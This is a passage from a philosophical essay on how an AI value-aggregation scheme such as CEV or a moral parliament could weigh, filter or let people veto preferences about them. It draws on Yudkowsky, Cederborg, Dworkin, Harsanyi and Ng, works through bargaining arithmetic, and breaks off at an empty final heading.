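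1. A small number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics, and want the AI to hurt the heretics as much as possible. They sincerely think this is right and are not using it as a bargaining tactic.
2. If there is no deal, their delegates vote for this maximum punishment, since they believe that even a few votes have some chance of winning.
3. The heretics' delegates believe the same, so they treat those few votes as a real risk.
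4. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in return for a large chance of a lesser one.
5. The heretics' delegates can remove the risk only by offering such a deal. Most of them will vote for the lesser punishment as long as it seems better to them than a small chance of the maximum.

The lesser punishment can be severe, as long as it is much less bad than the worst thing a superintelligence could devise. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. If the maximum punishment is far worse than even this, the procedure treats the heretics as nearly indifferent between the lesser punishment and the future they wanted most.

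The danger that drives this bargain is also imaginary, because the option with the most votes wins and the fanatics could never get the most votes. The heretics' delegates vote for their own clients' torment to avoid a lottery that nobody will hold. Newberry and Ord think it harmless to stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know the real voting rule. The stipulation is awkward in CEV, where the delegates are supposed to represent what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

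In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He called the dangerous case "negative skew", in which a hostile party can do far more harm with a given amount of resources than a friendly party can do good. If 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, he thought they could "steal the entire future". He concluded that negotiations should not start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

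### One hostile delegate in a hundred

Yudkowsky's numbers are easy to check. Suppose that 99 delegates are ordinary and one is hostile. If any ordinary delegate wins the lottery, all the ordinary delegates get +1, and if the hostile one wins, they each get −100. An empty world is worth 0. Without a deal, each ordinary delegate expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than an empty world, so they would rather let the hostile delegate have every resource than face the lottery. If a hostile win would give them −10,000, their expected value is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and they would accept anything better than that, including a certain future almost as bad as the −100 that was previously only a remote risk.

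These figures show the most that ordinary delegates would concede, which may be more than they would have to. The Nash solution gives one estimate of the actual deal. Suppose that the hostile delegate would be as satisfied with owning all resources as with winning the lottery, and that it gets nothing if anyone else wins. If it takes a share s of the resources in return for leaving people alone, each ordinary delegate gets 1 − s. Let D be the harm that a hostile win would do to each of them. The Nash product has one factor for each of the hundred delegates, and it is largest at

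s = 0.01 + 0.0001 × D,

up to a maximum of 1.

| Harm from a hostile win (D) | Ordinary delegate's expectation without a deal | Most the hostile delegate could demand | Its share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% of resources | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | All resources | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | All resources and some harm | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | All resources and great harm | 100% |

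With Yudkowsky's figure of −100, the hostile delegate could take the whole future only if it could make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In a Nash bargain it would get 2%, which is still double what it would get if it wanted only resources, and its share rises with the harm it wants to do. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes the same pattern, in which someone who wants to do minor harm can ask for something minor, and the largest advantage goes to whoever wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible.

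Vegans also gain influence in this parliament, but for a different reason. They care so much about animals that they will give up other things to protect them, and the other delegates lose little by agreeing to that protection. The hostile delegate doesn't need to give up anything it values. Its power comes from how badly the others want to avoid what it would do if it won, so a designer may be able to remove that power without taking away the vegans' influence.

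### Rarity, reflection and intense happiness

Perhaps there are too few true fanatics to matter. If they make up a fraction p of the delegates, the Nash calculation gives them a share of p + p²D. If one delegate in a million is a fanatic, D would have to be about a trillion for the fanatics to get everything. If D could be no more than a million, because nothing could be more than a million times as bad for an ordinary person as an ordinary win is good, they would get at most two millionths of the resources.

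That is quite reassuring, but it assumes a limit on how bad an outcome can be by an ordinary delegate's values. Cederborg's example has no such limit, and a superintelligence looking for the worst possible outcome would get as close to any limit as it could. The Nash solution is also only one guess at what the delegates would agree to. If the fanatics could make a final offer, they could demand everything once D reached about a million.

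The argument that hostile preferences are rare is stronger in the setting for which Bostrom designed his parliament, where one person is uncertain between moral theories. Cederborg points out that it would be very surprising if one of the theories a person found plausible called for hurting another of them. Among billions of people, however, he thinks it certain that some want to hurt others.

Reflection might remove the fanatics. People who call for eternal torment may be confused about the facts or their own motives, and their extrapolated volitions might not include it, just as Fred's did not include killing Steve. But the parliament would still reward whichever delegates wanted to do the most harm after reflection. To be safe, a designer would have to know that reflection removes nearly all such wishes, not just that it softens most people, and evidence about how common spite is today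 can't establish that by itself. If the parliament is safe only because extrapolation has already removed cruel preferences, then extrapolation is filtering preferences, and a designer who argues for counting all of them has to defend that filter.

A more technical reply is that happiness might become as intense as suffering. In animals shaped by evolution, the worst pain may be far more intense than the greatest pleasure, but an AI could design minds without this imbalance. If a hostile win were only as bad as an ordinary win is good, D would be 1, and the ordinary delegates would expect 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 without a deal. The hostile delegate could then demand at most 2% of the resources, and the Nash solution would give it just over 1%.

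This would help if everyone judged a future by adding up happiness and suffering, but many people don't. A mother might refuse to accept a small risk of her son being tortured, however much bliss it brought her or strangers. The numbers in the bargain measure what her delegate would trade, and designing happier minds would not change them unless she cared about those minds enough to accept the risk.

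### Majority rule and adding up utilities

If the imagined lottery causes the trouble, telling the delegates that the majority wins would fix it, because one fanatic in a hundred would then have no power. But Cederborg shows that this creates a different danger. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Any voting rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing such an option whenever one exists, would therefore select it, however weakly the majority prefers it.

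Ordinary politics offers some protection here. Persecuting half a country is difficult and can lead to civil war, so a majority that barely cares will leave the minority alone. A superintelligence could remove both the difficulty and the risk. Bostrom therefore had a good reason to include the imagined lottery. It would make this majority back down at once, since its members would face a 49% chance of losing to people they had refused to bargain with.

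Adding up utilities is another way to count every preference without a lottery, but the utilities first need a common scale. One proposal rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely that person's ratings of the options are spread. Cederborg considers a man called Bob who wants one exact successor AI, so he gives that option the highest possible rating and every other option the lowest.

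With N options, Bob's ratings have a variance of about 1/N, so rescaling them to a variance of 1 puts his favourite about √N above the rest. After the same rescaling, someone whose ratings are spread evenly has a gap of only about 3.5 between best and worst. If there are 10²² possible designs, Bob's gap is 10¹¹, enough for him to outvote some 29 billion such people who rate his favourite worst. Bob therefore gets his favourite even if it is terrible for everyone else, whether or not he is hostile to them.

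Cederborg attributes all these failures to the same fault. Billions of other people decide which preferences about you the AI adopts, and you have no meaningful influence over that decision. He proposes giving each person such influence.

### Changing the baseline

Yudkowsky's conclusion was narrower, and a designer can act on it without excluding anyone's preferences. Suppose that if the talks fail, each of the hundred delegates controls a hundredth of the resources and cannot interfere with anyone else. The ordinary delegates agree about how to use their shares, so each gets 0.99 without a deal. They will refuse to give the hostile delegate more than the 1% it already has, whether it would have liked to inflict −100 or −10,000, because D no longer appears in the calculation. The hostile delegate still wants to hurt people, and that wish still counts in the bargain, but the delegate can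 no longer demand concessions in return for holding back.

Drawing lots was harmless in the earlier example with A and B, because the winner could only do more of what it could already do with its own half. Here the winner also gains control over everyone else.

Cederborg considers a different repair, which keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. He rejects it because, with billions of people, anything the AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for somebody, so delegates would have no option left to vote for. Two people can be enough to cause this, if one is a heretic and the other would rather have no AI than an AI that spares the heretics. Under mutual non-interference, someone who rejects every deal does less damage, because the others keep their own shares and can still make deals among themselves.

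The new baseline also has drawbacks, many of them for people who want to protect others. The vegans now start from a world in which other people may raise animals for slaughter on their own shares, and the vegans must offer something in return for every change they want. If Arbital is right that few people will care much about eating real animals, the vegans may not have to give up much. They will have to give up more if some people value the practice highly, and a sadist who owns his victims outright could demand a great deal to release them. The designer could prevent such demands by counting the sadist's cruelty as interference, but would then have to decide which creatures the baseline protects.

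A designer who makes non-interference the baseline has taken a moral stand before the bargaining starts. The man who believes that his neighbours' souls are at stake could object to this baseline just as he objected to a filter, because although his wish still counts, his neighbours start with the right to refuse him.

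## The view that some preferences should be removed or discounted

A baseline of non-interference favours some people's values before the bargaining starts. A designer willing to do that could more directly give certain preferences no weight, however many people hold them. Such proposals are older than CEV and come mainly from critics and reformers of utilitarianism, who wanted to exclude prejudices when adding up people's preferences.

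### What to leave out

Dworkin's example, as Chang recounts it, was a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarianism attracted people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a black applicant's chances depend on how much other people like or respect him, as well as on how many of them want the same place. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting". His rule also covers kindly preferences, such as those of a white man who wishes black people well but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites.

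The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In an essay in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he starts from a person's "true" preferences, those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were calm. He then excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences. He argues that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, since Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of his personality.

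At that stage Harsanyi excluded people's moral preferences but still counted altruistic ones, which he classed as personal. He later adopted Dworkin's wider rule. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he insisted that altruism is real and that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness, not their own, but he excluded all external preferences from the total that society should maximize.

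Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, excludes concern for others that leaves your own happiness unchanged, but keeps concern that makes you happy or sad. Suppose a lottery will decide which of two women dies. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the woman with relatives survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Ng counts that suffering, and objects that Dworkin's rule would disregard a mother's grief for her child.

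Economists sometimes doubt that people care about others beyond the effect on their own happiness. Ng answers with a choice between two buttons. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else a pleasant life. You won't remember the choice afterwards, so guilt can't reduce your happiness, but most people would still press the second button.

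### A weight for each kind of preference

One formula covers all these proposals. For each option, add up over everyone

total = sum of (personal + w × external),

where w lies between 0 and 1 and may differ for each kind of external preference. If every preference counts, w is 1 throughout. The proposals above set it as follows.

| | Concern for others | Moral views about others' lives | Malice |
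|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsanyi in 1982 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsanyi later | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ng | 0, except for effects on one's own happiness | The same | The same |

Suppose Ann and Ben both need the last dose of a medicine, and each values it at 10. Two bystanders each value Ben's getting it at 3. If the bystanders' preferences get full weight (w = 1), Ben wins 16 to 10. If they get no weight (w = 0), Ann and Ben tie, and tossing a coin would be fair.

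On some of these views, it matters why the bystanders favour Ben. If they are his sisters and would grieve for him, Ng counts their grief but Dworkin does not. If they favour him only because they hate Ann, Harsanyi would always have ignored their preference. Ng would ignore the hatred but would have to count any pleasure they took in her death.

A low weight does not protect Ann, because any w above zero breaks the tie in Ben's favour. Even if Ann's need rose to 12 and w were only 0.01, each bystander would add 0.03, and 67 of them would outweigh the difference. For the same reason, Chang thinks a liberal theory has to exclude external preferences rather than discount them.

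The weight also works inside a bargain. In the earlier example, A and B divided one unit of resources, and B lost k for every unit A spent. With B's objection discounted, the Nash solution gives A a share of

1/(2(1 + wk)).

When k is 1, A gets a quarter of everything if the weight w is 1, a third if w is 1/2, and half if w is 0. Setting w to 0 also stops B's delegate from bargaining away B's whole share out of altruism. But A then gets half of everything even if A will use that half to beat a child.

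### Whether it is double counting

Hart replied to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's phrase "double counting" begs the question, because counting a bystander's wish looks like counting something twice only to someone who has already decided that the wish shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase only to summarize his argument.

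Ng states the charge more exactly, using a society of two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second cares about her own welfare and, half as much, about his.

| Option | His welfare | Her welfare | Total welfare | Total of their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Adding up preferences favours y, though x has more total welfare. This is because the man's welfare counts one and a half times, once as his own and another half through the woman's concern for him. Her concern therefore tips the total towards y, even though she prefers x by 8 to 5 on her own scale.

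Whether that is a mistake depends on what the total is for. Ng wants to measure happiness, and a measure of happiness should not include the same happiness twice. But if the aim is to satisfy people's wishes, Ann, Ben and the two bystanders have one wish each, and each has been counted once. Delegates in a bargain represent what their clients want, which may have little to do with happiness, so the double-counting objection is weaker there.

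The remaining complaint is about equality. Ann loses the medicine because she has fewer admirers, and she can fairly object that her popularity has nothing to do with her claim to it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) similarly treats "double-valuing" a preference as a moral inconsistency, whatever its effect on the sum.

### Altruism and justice

In a letter to the *New York Review of Books* about Dworkin's argument, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that any case for welfare programmes or charity must depend on external preferences. If so, a rule that excludes external preferences to keep out malice would also exclude the wish to feed the poor.

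People who are already included in the total don't need other people's concern for them to be counted as well. A hungry man's wish for food is personal and counts in full, so his need can justify a welfare programme even if the pity taxpayers feel for him is excluded. Ng similarly reasons that once the total gives everyone's welfare full weight, other people's concern for that welfare adds nothing.

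The answer fails for anyone whose preferences aren't counted in the total, such as animals. Arbital's page defends giving animals no delegates in CEV partly because their extrapolated volitions might be very strange. If a designer sets w to zero for concern about animals, vegans can't bargain for animals' protection, and the designer would have to protect them some other way. Harsanyi would also leave out people's wishes about the distant future and remote parts of the universe. He expected sensible people to give these wishes little priority, but they may be most of what the delegates have to discuss in a bargain over the whole future.

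Dworkin had a second argument, which applies to political and moral convictions. A Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied than Jews is proposing a rival to utilitarianism, and Dworkin held that a utilitarian cannot stay neutral about a theory that contradicts utilitarianism. Chang replies that this would exclude every rival theory, including John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice. A utilitarian can also reject a theory and still count the preferences of the people who believe it, without contradiction. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* adds that if the Nazi's preference won the count, the result would be justified for utilitarian reasons, which would undercut the Nazi's claim that his theory is true.

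Chang finds it odd for a utilitarian to act on views because they are popular, even though he believes they are false. That is a fair criticism of someone who is confident in his moral theory, but CEV is for people who aren't. Its designers hope to learn what people would believe after much more thought, and excluding moral convictions would discard much of what they hope to learn.

A narrower rule might keep Rawls's preferences and exclude the Nazi's. Chang cites a proposal by the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker to exclude only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. But as another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, pointed out, someone can think it immoral for women to do certain jobs without thinking that women matter less than men. Baker's rule would allow that preference, along with many other meddlesome preferences held by people who sincerely respect those they want to control.

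### Personal preferences that rest on prejudice

Suppose a tenant wants a flat in a building with no immigrants. His wish concerns his own home, so it looks personal, but he has it only because he despises immigrants. Dworkin would exclude personal preferences that are "parasitic upon external preferences".

This rule covers many innocent preferences too. Chang's examples include an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more, and environmentalists who enjoy recycling because they believe in it. A planner who ignored the satisfaction these people get from acting on their beliefs would see only wasted effort and would have a reason to make them stop. Kaplow and Shavell imagine an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but does because she enjoys pleasing an audience; the rule would keep her from performing.

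Chang therefore counts whatever people want for their own lives, including what they want for moral reasons, and excludes only their wishes about how others live. He would count a wish not to come across pornography in the street, but not a wish that nobody look at it at home. This rule handles the ascetic and the singer well, but it is less clear about the tenant, whose neighbours are part of his surroundings and also have lives of their own. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined the "goods" that personal preferences are about, and suggests that he may have meant only sensory or physical experiences. But even under that definition, a tenant's dislike of seeing immigrants on the stairs would count as a personal preference.

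People can also disagree about whose preference rests on contempt. Dworkin defended a right to pornography by discounting the moral disapproval of those who wanted to ban it. The article *Pornography* argues that his reasoning helps to justify the ban if we take seriously the feminist description of pornography as the subordination of women. If buyers want it because they hold women in contempt, Dworkin's rule seems to exclude the buyers' preferences. Someone would have to settle the dispute about pornography before applying the rule.

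### When everyone wants the excluded thing

Giving external preferences any weight w below 1 can produce an outcome that everybody likes less than an available alternative. Suppose two neighbours can both keep tidy gardens or both let them grow wild, and a high wall stops each from seeing the other's garden. Each gets a personal value of 5 from wild gardens, which are less work, and 4 from tidy ones. Each also cares, on principle, that the other's garden is tidy, and values that at 3. Both therefore prefer tidy gardens, by 7 to 5. With w = 0, wild gardens win by a combined 10 to 8, and tidy ones win only if w exceeds a third.

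A defender of filtering can say that a person's wishes about a garden behind a wall are not part of their well-being, so nobody is worse off, but this would be hard to justify to the neighbours. Chang would instead let unanimous preference override the filter. He describes ways to do this that avoid the circular rankings Kaplow and Shavell warned of but violate other conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose.

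Bargaining allows a more practical version of Chang's idea. The designer could use filtered preferences to set the disagreement point, then let the delegates trade on all their preferences. The neighbours' delegates would start from wild gardens and immediately agree to tidy them. Malicious delegates could trade too, but only for things that others were willing to give up from a protected starting point. The filter would then have much the same effect as a baseline of non-interference.

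### Goodin's grounds for laundering

Why should anyone accept the removal of their own preferences? The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), calls the practice "laundering" and looks for reasons that the holder of a preference already has, or has accepted by taking part in a collective decision. He gives five:

- People's choices sometimes misrepresent what they want, for example when they lack information.
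- People may agree to give up their wishes to meddle on condition that others do the same.
- Someone may have a preference that he wishes he did not have.
- Someone's other commitments may imply that a preference should give way. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt usually has plans that depend on staying healthy.
- The reasons for adding up preferences in the first place may rule some of them out, as Harsanyi's argument from goodwill does.

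The first, third and fourth of these correct a person by that person's own standards, much as extrapolation does. Goodin tries to extend the fourth to sadists. A sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog because other people recognize the man's dignity. If public policy denied that dignity, the pleasure would disappear, so the sadist's own preferences imply that policy should respect it. The argument is ingenious, but it applies only to sadists who want to degrade someone, because those who simply enjoy causing pain don't need others to recognize their victim's dignity.

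Goodin also distinguishes input filters, which exclude certain preferences from a decision, from output filters, which forbid certain results. A right is normally an output filter, so nasty preferences can still influence the choice among the results that remain, as they did when Prude and Lewd bargained away their rights. Goodin thinks excluding a nasty preference matters even when it would have lost, because giving it official weight is already an insult to the people it concerns.

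Many legislatures already forbid members to insult one another, and his modest practical proposal is to extend that rule to insults to citizens. He admits that racist bills could still pass if their sponsors gave other reasons, and that the rule would be little more than a polite fiction. A filter on idealized delegates could do more, because a system that could extrapolate someone's volition would also have access to that person's motives.

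### Filters in CEV

Idealization may already filter out some of these preferences, as it did with Fred's plan to kill Steve. Hearing more arguments can do the same. In one of Arbital's examples, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations would change your mind.

Harsanyi's true preferences are close to what Yudkowsky means by extrapolated volition, and Harsanyi thought that malice might survive the correction. That is why he added a second step. Yudkowsky also has a second step, though only as a precaution. It would matter if, for example, most people turned out to be willing to own and hurt artificial minds. The procedure has three stages:

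1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition and works out the combined result. If anyone extrapolated in this way would worry about the later check, the AI deletes the worry, so that the check cannot influence the result in advance.
2. The AI extrapolates the volitions of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve the result or reject it, but cannot amend it. They must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, and ignore any hope of getting something better by saying no. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
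3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops those parts of people that would act without any concern for others if they held unchecked power. The contributors then vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Yudkowsky wanted the third stage to have a kind of poetic justice. People who believe the powerful may disregard others can hardly complain when others use their power to disregard the part of them that believes this. The reasoning resembles Dworkin's argument about the Nazi, but instead of assuming that utilitarianism is true, CEV makes the much weaker assumption that other people's volitions should count. The third stage drops only what is opposed to that assumption.

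It would probably drop the wish of Cederborg's fanatics to torment heretics, provided the contributors had first rejected a result that included the torment. It would not stop the man who wants his neighbours to give up their religion for the sake of their souls, because he cares about their welfare and would still care about it if he had unchecked power.

It is also unclear how to divide a person's values into parts. A mother's devotion to her own child, taken by itself, includes no concern for strangers. If the AI dropped every preference like this, people would lose much of what they value most. If it kept the devotion because the mother also cares about strangers, it might by the same reasoning have to keep a good deal of malice in people who are kind to most others.

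### Who chooses the filter, and who would accept it

In Yudkowsky's procedure, the contributors decide whether to use the filter. Arbital's page notes a danger in letting a project's members reject a result they dislike. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at the future it proposed, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them. One safeguard is that the contributors' extrapolated volitions vote, since the Greeks might have stopped valuing such deaths on reflection. Another suggestion is to have a single volunteer look at the result and report only yes or no.

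Neither safeguard helps if the contributors' values remain bad after reflection. Selfish contributors could approve a future that is terrible for everyone else, and the AI would then never reach the third stage. Weighting by contribution also gives a large funder more say in the check than a small one. In his comment on the page, Christiano doubted that any weighting was obvious enough to end the argument. People could demand equal weight for everyone alive, for every human who has ever lived, or for every creature whose volition an AI could extrapolate, while the rich might want weight in proportion to current influence.

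Whether the parties would agree to a filter depends partly on what they get in return. Goodin compares the bargain to constitutional rights, which stop majorities from doing some things they want to do. He notes that the public thinks poorly of some of these rights, yet few people have seriously demanded their repeal. He thinks this is partly because people accept limits on their own demands in exchange for limits on everyone else's. But he admits that some minorities are so weak that the majority will never need their forbearance, and only moral principle protects them. The problem is worse among idealized delegates, who would know exactly how many others share their values and could not be moved by fear of ending up in the minority.

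A filter against cruelty would take little away from most people, and their delegates might well accept it without getting anything in return. Dworkin's wider filter would affect people very unequally. Someone who wants only a large house and a long life would lose nothing, while a vegan, a missionary and a conservationist would each lose the preferences they care about most, so their delegates would have strong reason to refuse.

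## The view that people should control preferences about themselves

With a filter, the designer or the contributors decide which preferences to drop. Cederborg would give that decision to the person the preference is about. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he suggests changing the parliamentary version of CEV so that a preference about a man called Steve counts only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

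- It is a form of concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule applies to everyone whose values the AI draws on. If Steve is ill, his sister's wish that he recover counts automatically. A colleague's wish that Steve shave off his beard counts only if Steve would approve. A fanatic's wish to see Steve tormented as a heretic almost certainly doesn't count.

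### What the rule does to a threat

A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a smaller version of the problem, in which five people share a cake and one of them is a sadist who wants to spank the others. Suppose they bargain as if a lottery would pick one person to decide everything, and each of the other four thinks a spanking is as bad as losing two slices. Each faces a one-in-five risk of being spanked and would give up 0.4 of a slice to avoid it, so the sadist could demand up to 1.6 extra slices. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI ignores his wish to spank anyone who does not approve. He could still take all the cake if he won the lottery, but the others would not need to give him extra slices to avoid a spanking.

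In the example of the fanatics and the heretics, the fanatics still want the maximum punishment, but under the rule their delegates' votes for it no longer put the heretics at risk. The heretics' delegates therefore have no reason to offer a lesser punishment instead. In the earlier calculation, D falls to zero and the hostile delegate's share falls to 1%. The AI would have to work out what Steve approves of before the bargaining starts. If it asked him while the lottery could still give him the worst outcome, he might approve the lesser punishment to avoid it.

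Cederborg's rule does not remove every threat. The 2023 note on Arbital covers people who don't want to hurt anyone but whose plans would be terrible for everyone else. Suppose a composer wants to fill the world with a sound that other people find unbearable, and does not care whether anybody hears it. In the lottery, he has as much bargaining power as a sadist who would do equal damage. The rule, read literally, would let him keep that power because his wish is about a sound.

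### Why Cederborg thinks it is necessary

The rule is an example of a more general requirement that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Cederborg argues for this requirement in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024). A membrane, in this literature, is a boundary around a person that an AI must not cross. Suppose an AI wants to hurt Steve but may not cross his membrane. It could create minds that Steve would care about and torment them elsewhere without telling him. The designers could forbid that, but a clever AI would find other methods that no human had thought of. Cederborg concludes that Steve is reliably safe only if the AI never comes to want to hurt him. Steve is one of billions of people, so he can influence what the AI wants only if its design gives him a say.

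This is a good argument for acting early, when the AI adopts its goals. It is less clear that Steve must be the one to act. If the AI adopted only kindly preferences, he would be safe without any influence.

Cederborg answers that nobody can list all the preferences that would lead to harm. In the discussion of his 2025 post, a commenter proposed removing people's wishes to frustrate other people's preferences. Cederborg replied with the example of George, who thinks it would be rather nice if heretics were put in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret. George does not define this treatment by what heretics want or suffer, so the proposal would not remove his wish. Cederborg's rule has an advantage over a fixed list here, because the heretics can refuse to let the wish count even if nobody had foreseen it.

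The requirement is not sufficient, because an AI can do things that Steve finds intolerable without wanting to hurt him. Cederborg's example is a historical monument that Steve thinks any AI must treat in a particular way. People who disagreed about the monument would have contradictory powers if everyone controlled everything they cared about, but not if they controlled only which preferences about themselves the AI adopts. A preference about two people can count only if it passes the test for both. Designers can therefore use the requirement to reject proposals that clearly fail it, but a proposal that meets it may still be unsafe.

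Cederborg says the rule gives nobody special treatment, since Steve has the same control as anyone else. But some people lose far more under it than others. Someone who wants only to be left alone gives up nothing, while Gregg, another of Cederborg's characters, loses what matters most to him, because he believes that any AI must punish heretics as severely as possible. Cederborg accepts that Gregg would reject the rule on sincere moral grounds, and thinks that any AI Gregg approved of would be a disaster for most people. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that any method of combining people's values involves moral choices by its designer. Here, the designer has decided that Steve's refusal takes priority over Gregg's conviction.

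Cederborg also thinks that an AI with this feature would not be a version of CEV, since it would no longer be doing what humanity as a group wants. He does not see that as a loss, because he thinks serving a group can be as bad for its members as serving a person can be for that person's cells. For example, an AI serving a man who wants to live on as a computer upload might destroy every cell in his body.

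### When is a preference about someone?

To apply the rule, the AI has to know whom each preference is about. The simplest test is to check whom the preference mentions. In an example from Arbital, a man wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks his motives are good, but he changes his mind when a printout of his emotions shows bitterness towards the people who wear them. If he had stayed bitter and still wanted the ban, his preference would mention only shoes, so under this test the people who wear them could not stop it from counting.

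One of Cederborg's examples from the 2025 discussion raises the same difficulty. Bob cannot bear the fate of the world being in the hands of an unethical AI, and he thinks an AI is unethical if it fails to punish heretics like Dave. Cederborg used Bob to show that removing hostile preferences would not protect Dave, since Bob is not mainly interested in seeing Dave suffer. A test based on whom a preference mentions would not protect Dave either, because Bob's wish is, on its face, about the AI's character.

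Under a wider test, a preference is about everyone it would affect. This covers the shoe ban and Bob's wish, but also nearly everything else. Suppose Maria wants the planet two degrees cooler. Her wish mentions nobody, so under a test based on whom a preference mentions, it counts even if it ruins Steve's farm. Under the wider test, it is about everyone alive, and any of them could refuse to let it count. Similarly, an old woman's wish that her language should survive is also about what other people's grandchildren will speak, because languages survive only if children learn them.

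A middle course would be to judge motive by asking whether someone would still want the thing if it made no difference to the people concerned. The bitter man would lose interest in a ban that did not bother anyone who wore green shoes. Maria would still want cooler weather on an empty planet. This test gives sensible results in both cases, but it would not exclude the composer's sound.

Some preferences are about two people at once. Suppose Bob wants to be as well off as Steve, so that his utility is −|b − s|, where b is his welfare and s is Steve's. Steve does not want Bob's wish to influence s. The AI could hold s fixed and treat the wish as a preference about b alone. Bob's wish is then best satisfied at b = 2 if the AI fixes s at 2, and at b = 8 if it fixes s at 8. The bargain has yet to determine Steve's actual welfare, which would be the natural value to use. If the AI instead ignores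 the wish altogether, Bob loses some influence over his own life.

Another approach is to protect boundaries directly instead of classifying preferences. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wants to "treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". Similarly, *my current research questions for membranes boundaries* suggests that people's caring should apply to the surroundings of such boundaries rather than to whole possible worlds. An AI could then check whether an action crosses Steve's boundary without knowing whom anyone's wish is about. This helps when someone wants to change Steve's body or read his letters. It is less useful for the climate, because everyone shares the same atmosphere, and it does nothing about the minds tormented out of his sight.

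### People who cannot approve, and people who would refuse

The rule protects the people whose values the AI draws on. A child born a century from now and any minds the AI creates are not among them and have no delegates. Read literally, the rule lets every preference about that child count, including cruel ones. A designer could extend the rule by counting only concern for future people's well-being, but the old woman might then have no say about her language if she valued it for its own sake.

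Asking what future people would approve of is risky, because whoever creates them may be able to choose the answer. A sect could create people who would approve of being its servants.

Punishment raises the opposite problem, because the person concerned can refuse. Suppose a woman commits a murder, and the victim's brother wants her to suffer for it. His wish is about her but isn't concern for her well-being, so she can stop it from counting. Other people's wish not to be murdered still counts in full because it is about themselves, at least if a preference is about whoever it mentions. The AI could confine her to keep them safe, or punish her if that would deter others. The rule therefore allows prevention and deterrence but gives no weight to retribution unless the offender accepts it.

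Some offenders might, on reflection, approve of their own punishment. A designer could also make an exception for crimes. But Gregg thinks heresy is a crime, so the designer would need a list of crimes that does not depend on what Gregg or anyone else wants to punish.

### Do many vetoes leave any common policy?

Cederborg objected that a veto over actions quickly leads to deadlock. He was responding to a proposal by the AI researcher known as Davidad to let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. In the 2025 discussion, the commenter tried to repair the proposal by instead comparing each action with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob might then accept some actions, because the AI he objects to would already exist in the baseline. Cederborg replied that someone else with Bob's morality might not regard an inactive AI as being in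 charge of anything, and would want it to stay inactive.

He added a case without hostility. Ancient builders used the stones of one Egyptian temple to build a later one, which was also destroyed. Intef believes that anyone with the power to do so must rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Both would rather lose the stones in an accident than see them put to the wrong use. Each can therefore block the other's plan, and each also objects if the AI deliberately leaves the stones alone. The commenter first estimated a 20% chance that no acceptable action exists, but later agreed that this was very likely.

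Under Cederborg's own rule, a veto stops a preference from counting but does not block an action. Intef's and Ahmose's wishes are about stones, so both count, and the bargain has to settle between them by a trade or a coin toss. No matter how many vetoes people use, the AI can still act on what they want for themselves, on their concern for one another, and on their wishes about things other than people.

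Deadlock can return if a preference counts as being about everyone it affects. If one person in a million refused to let Maria's wish about the climate count, there would be more than 8,000 refusals worldwide. For some wishes, the AI could drop only the part that concerns the people who refuse. A wish that everyone be vaccinated could still count for those who approve. The AI can't do this with the climate, because everyone shares it. If people vetoed every wish for a warmer, cooler or unchanged climate, the AI would have no basis for choosing a temperature, and leaving the climate alone would still favour some people. A workable rule therefore needs a fairly narrow test of what a preference is about, even though a narrow test is easier to get around.

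### Trading approval

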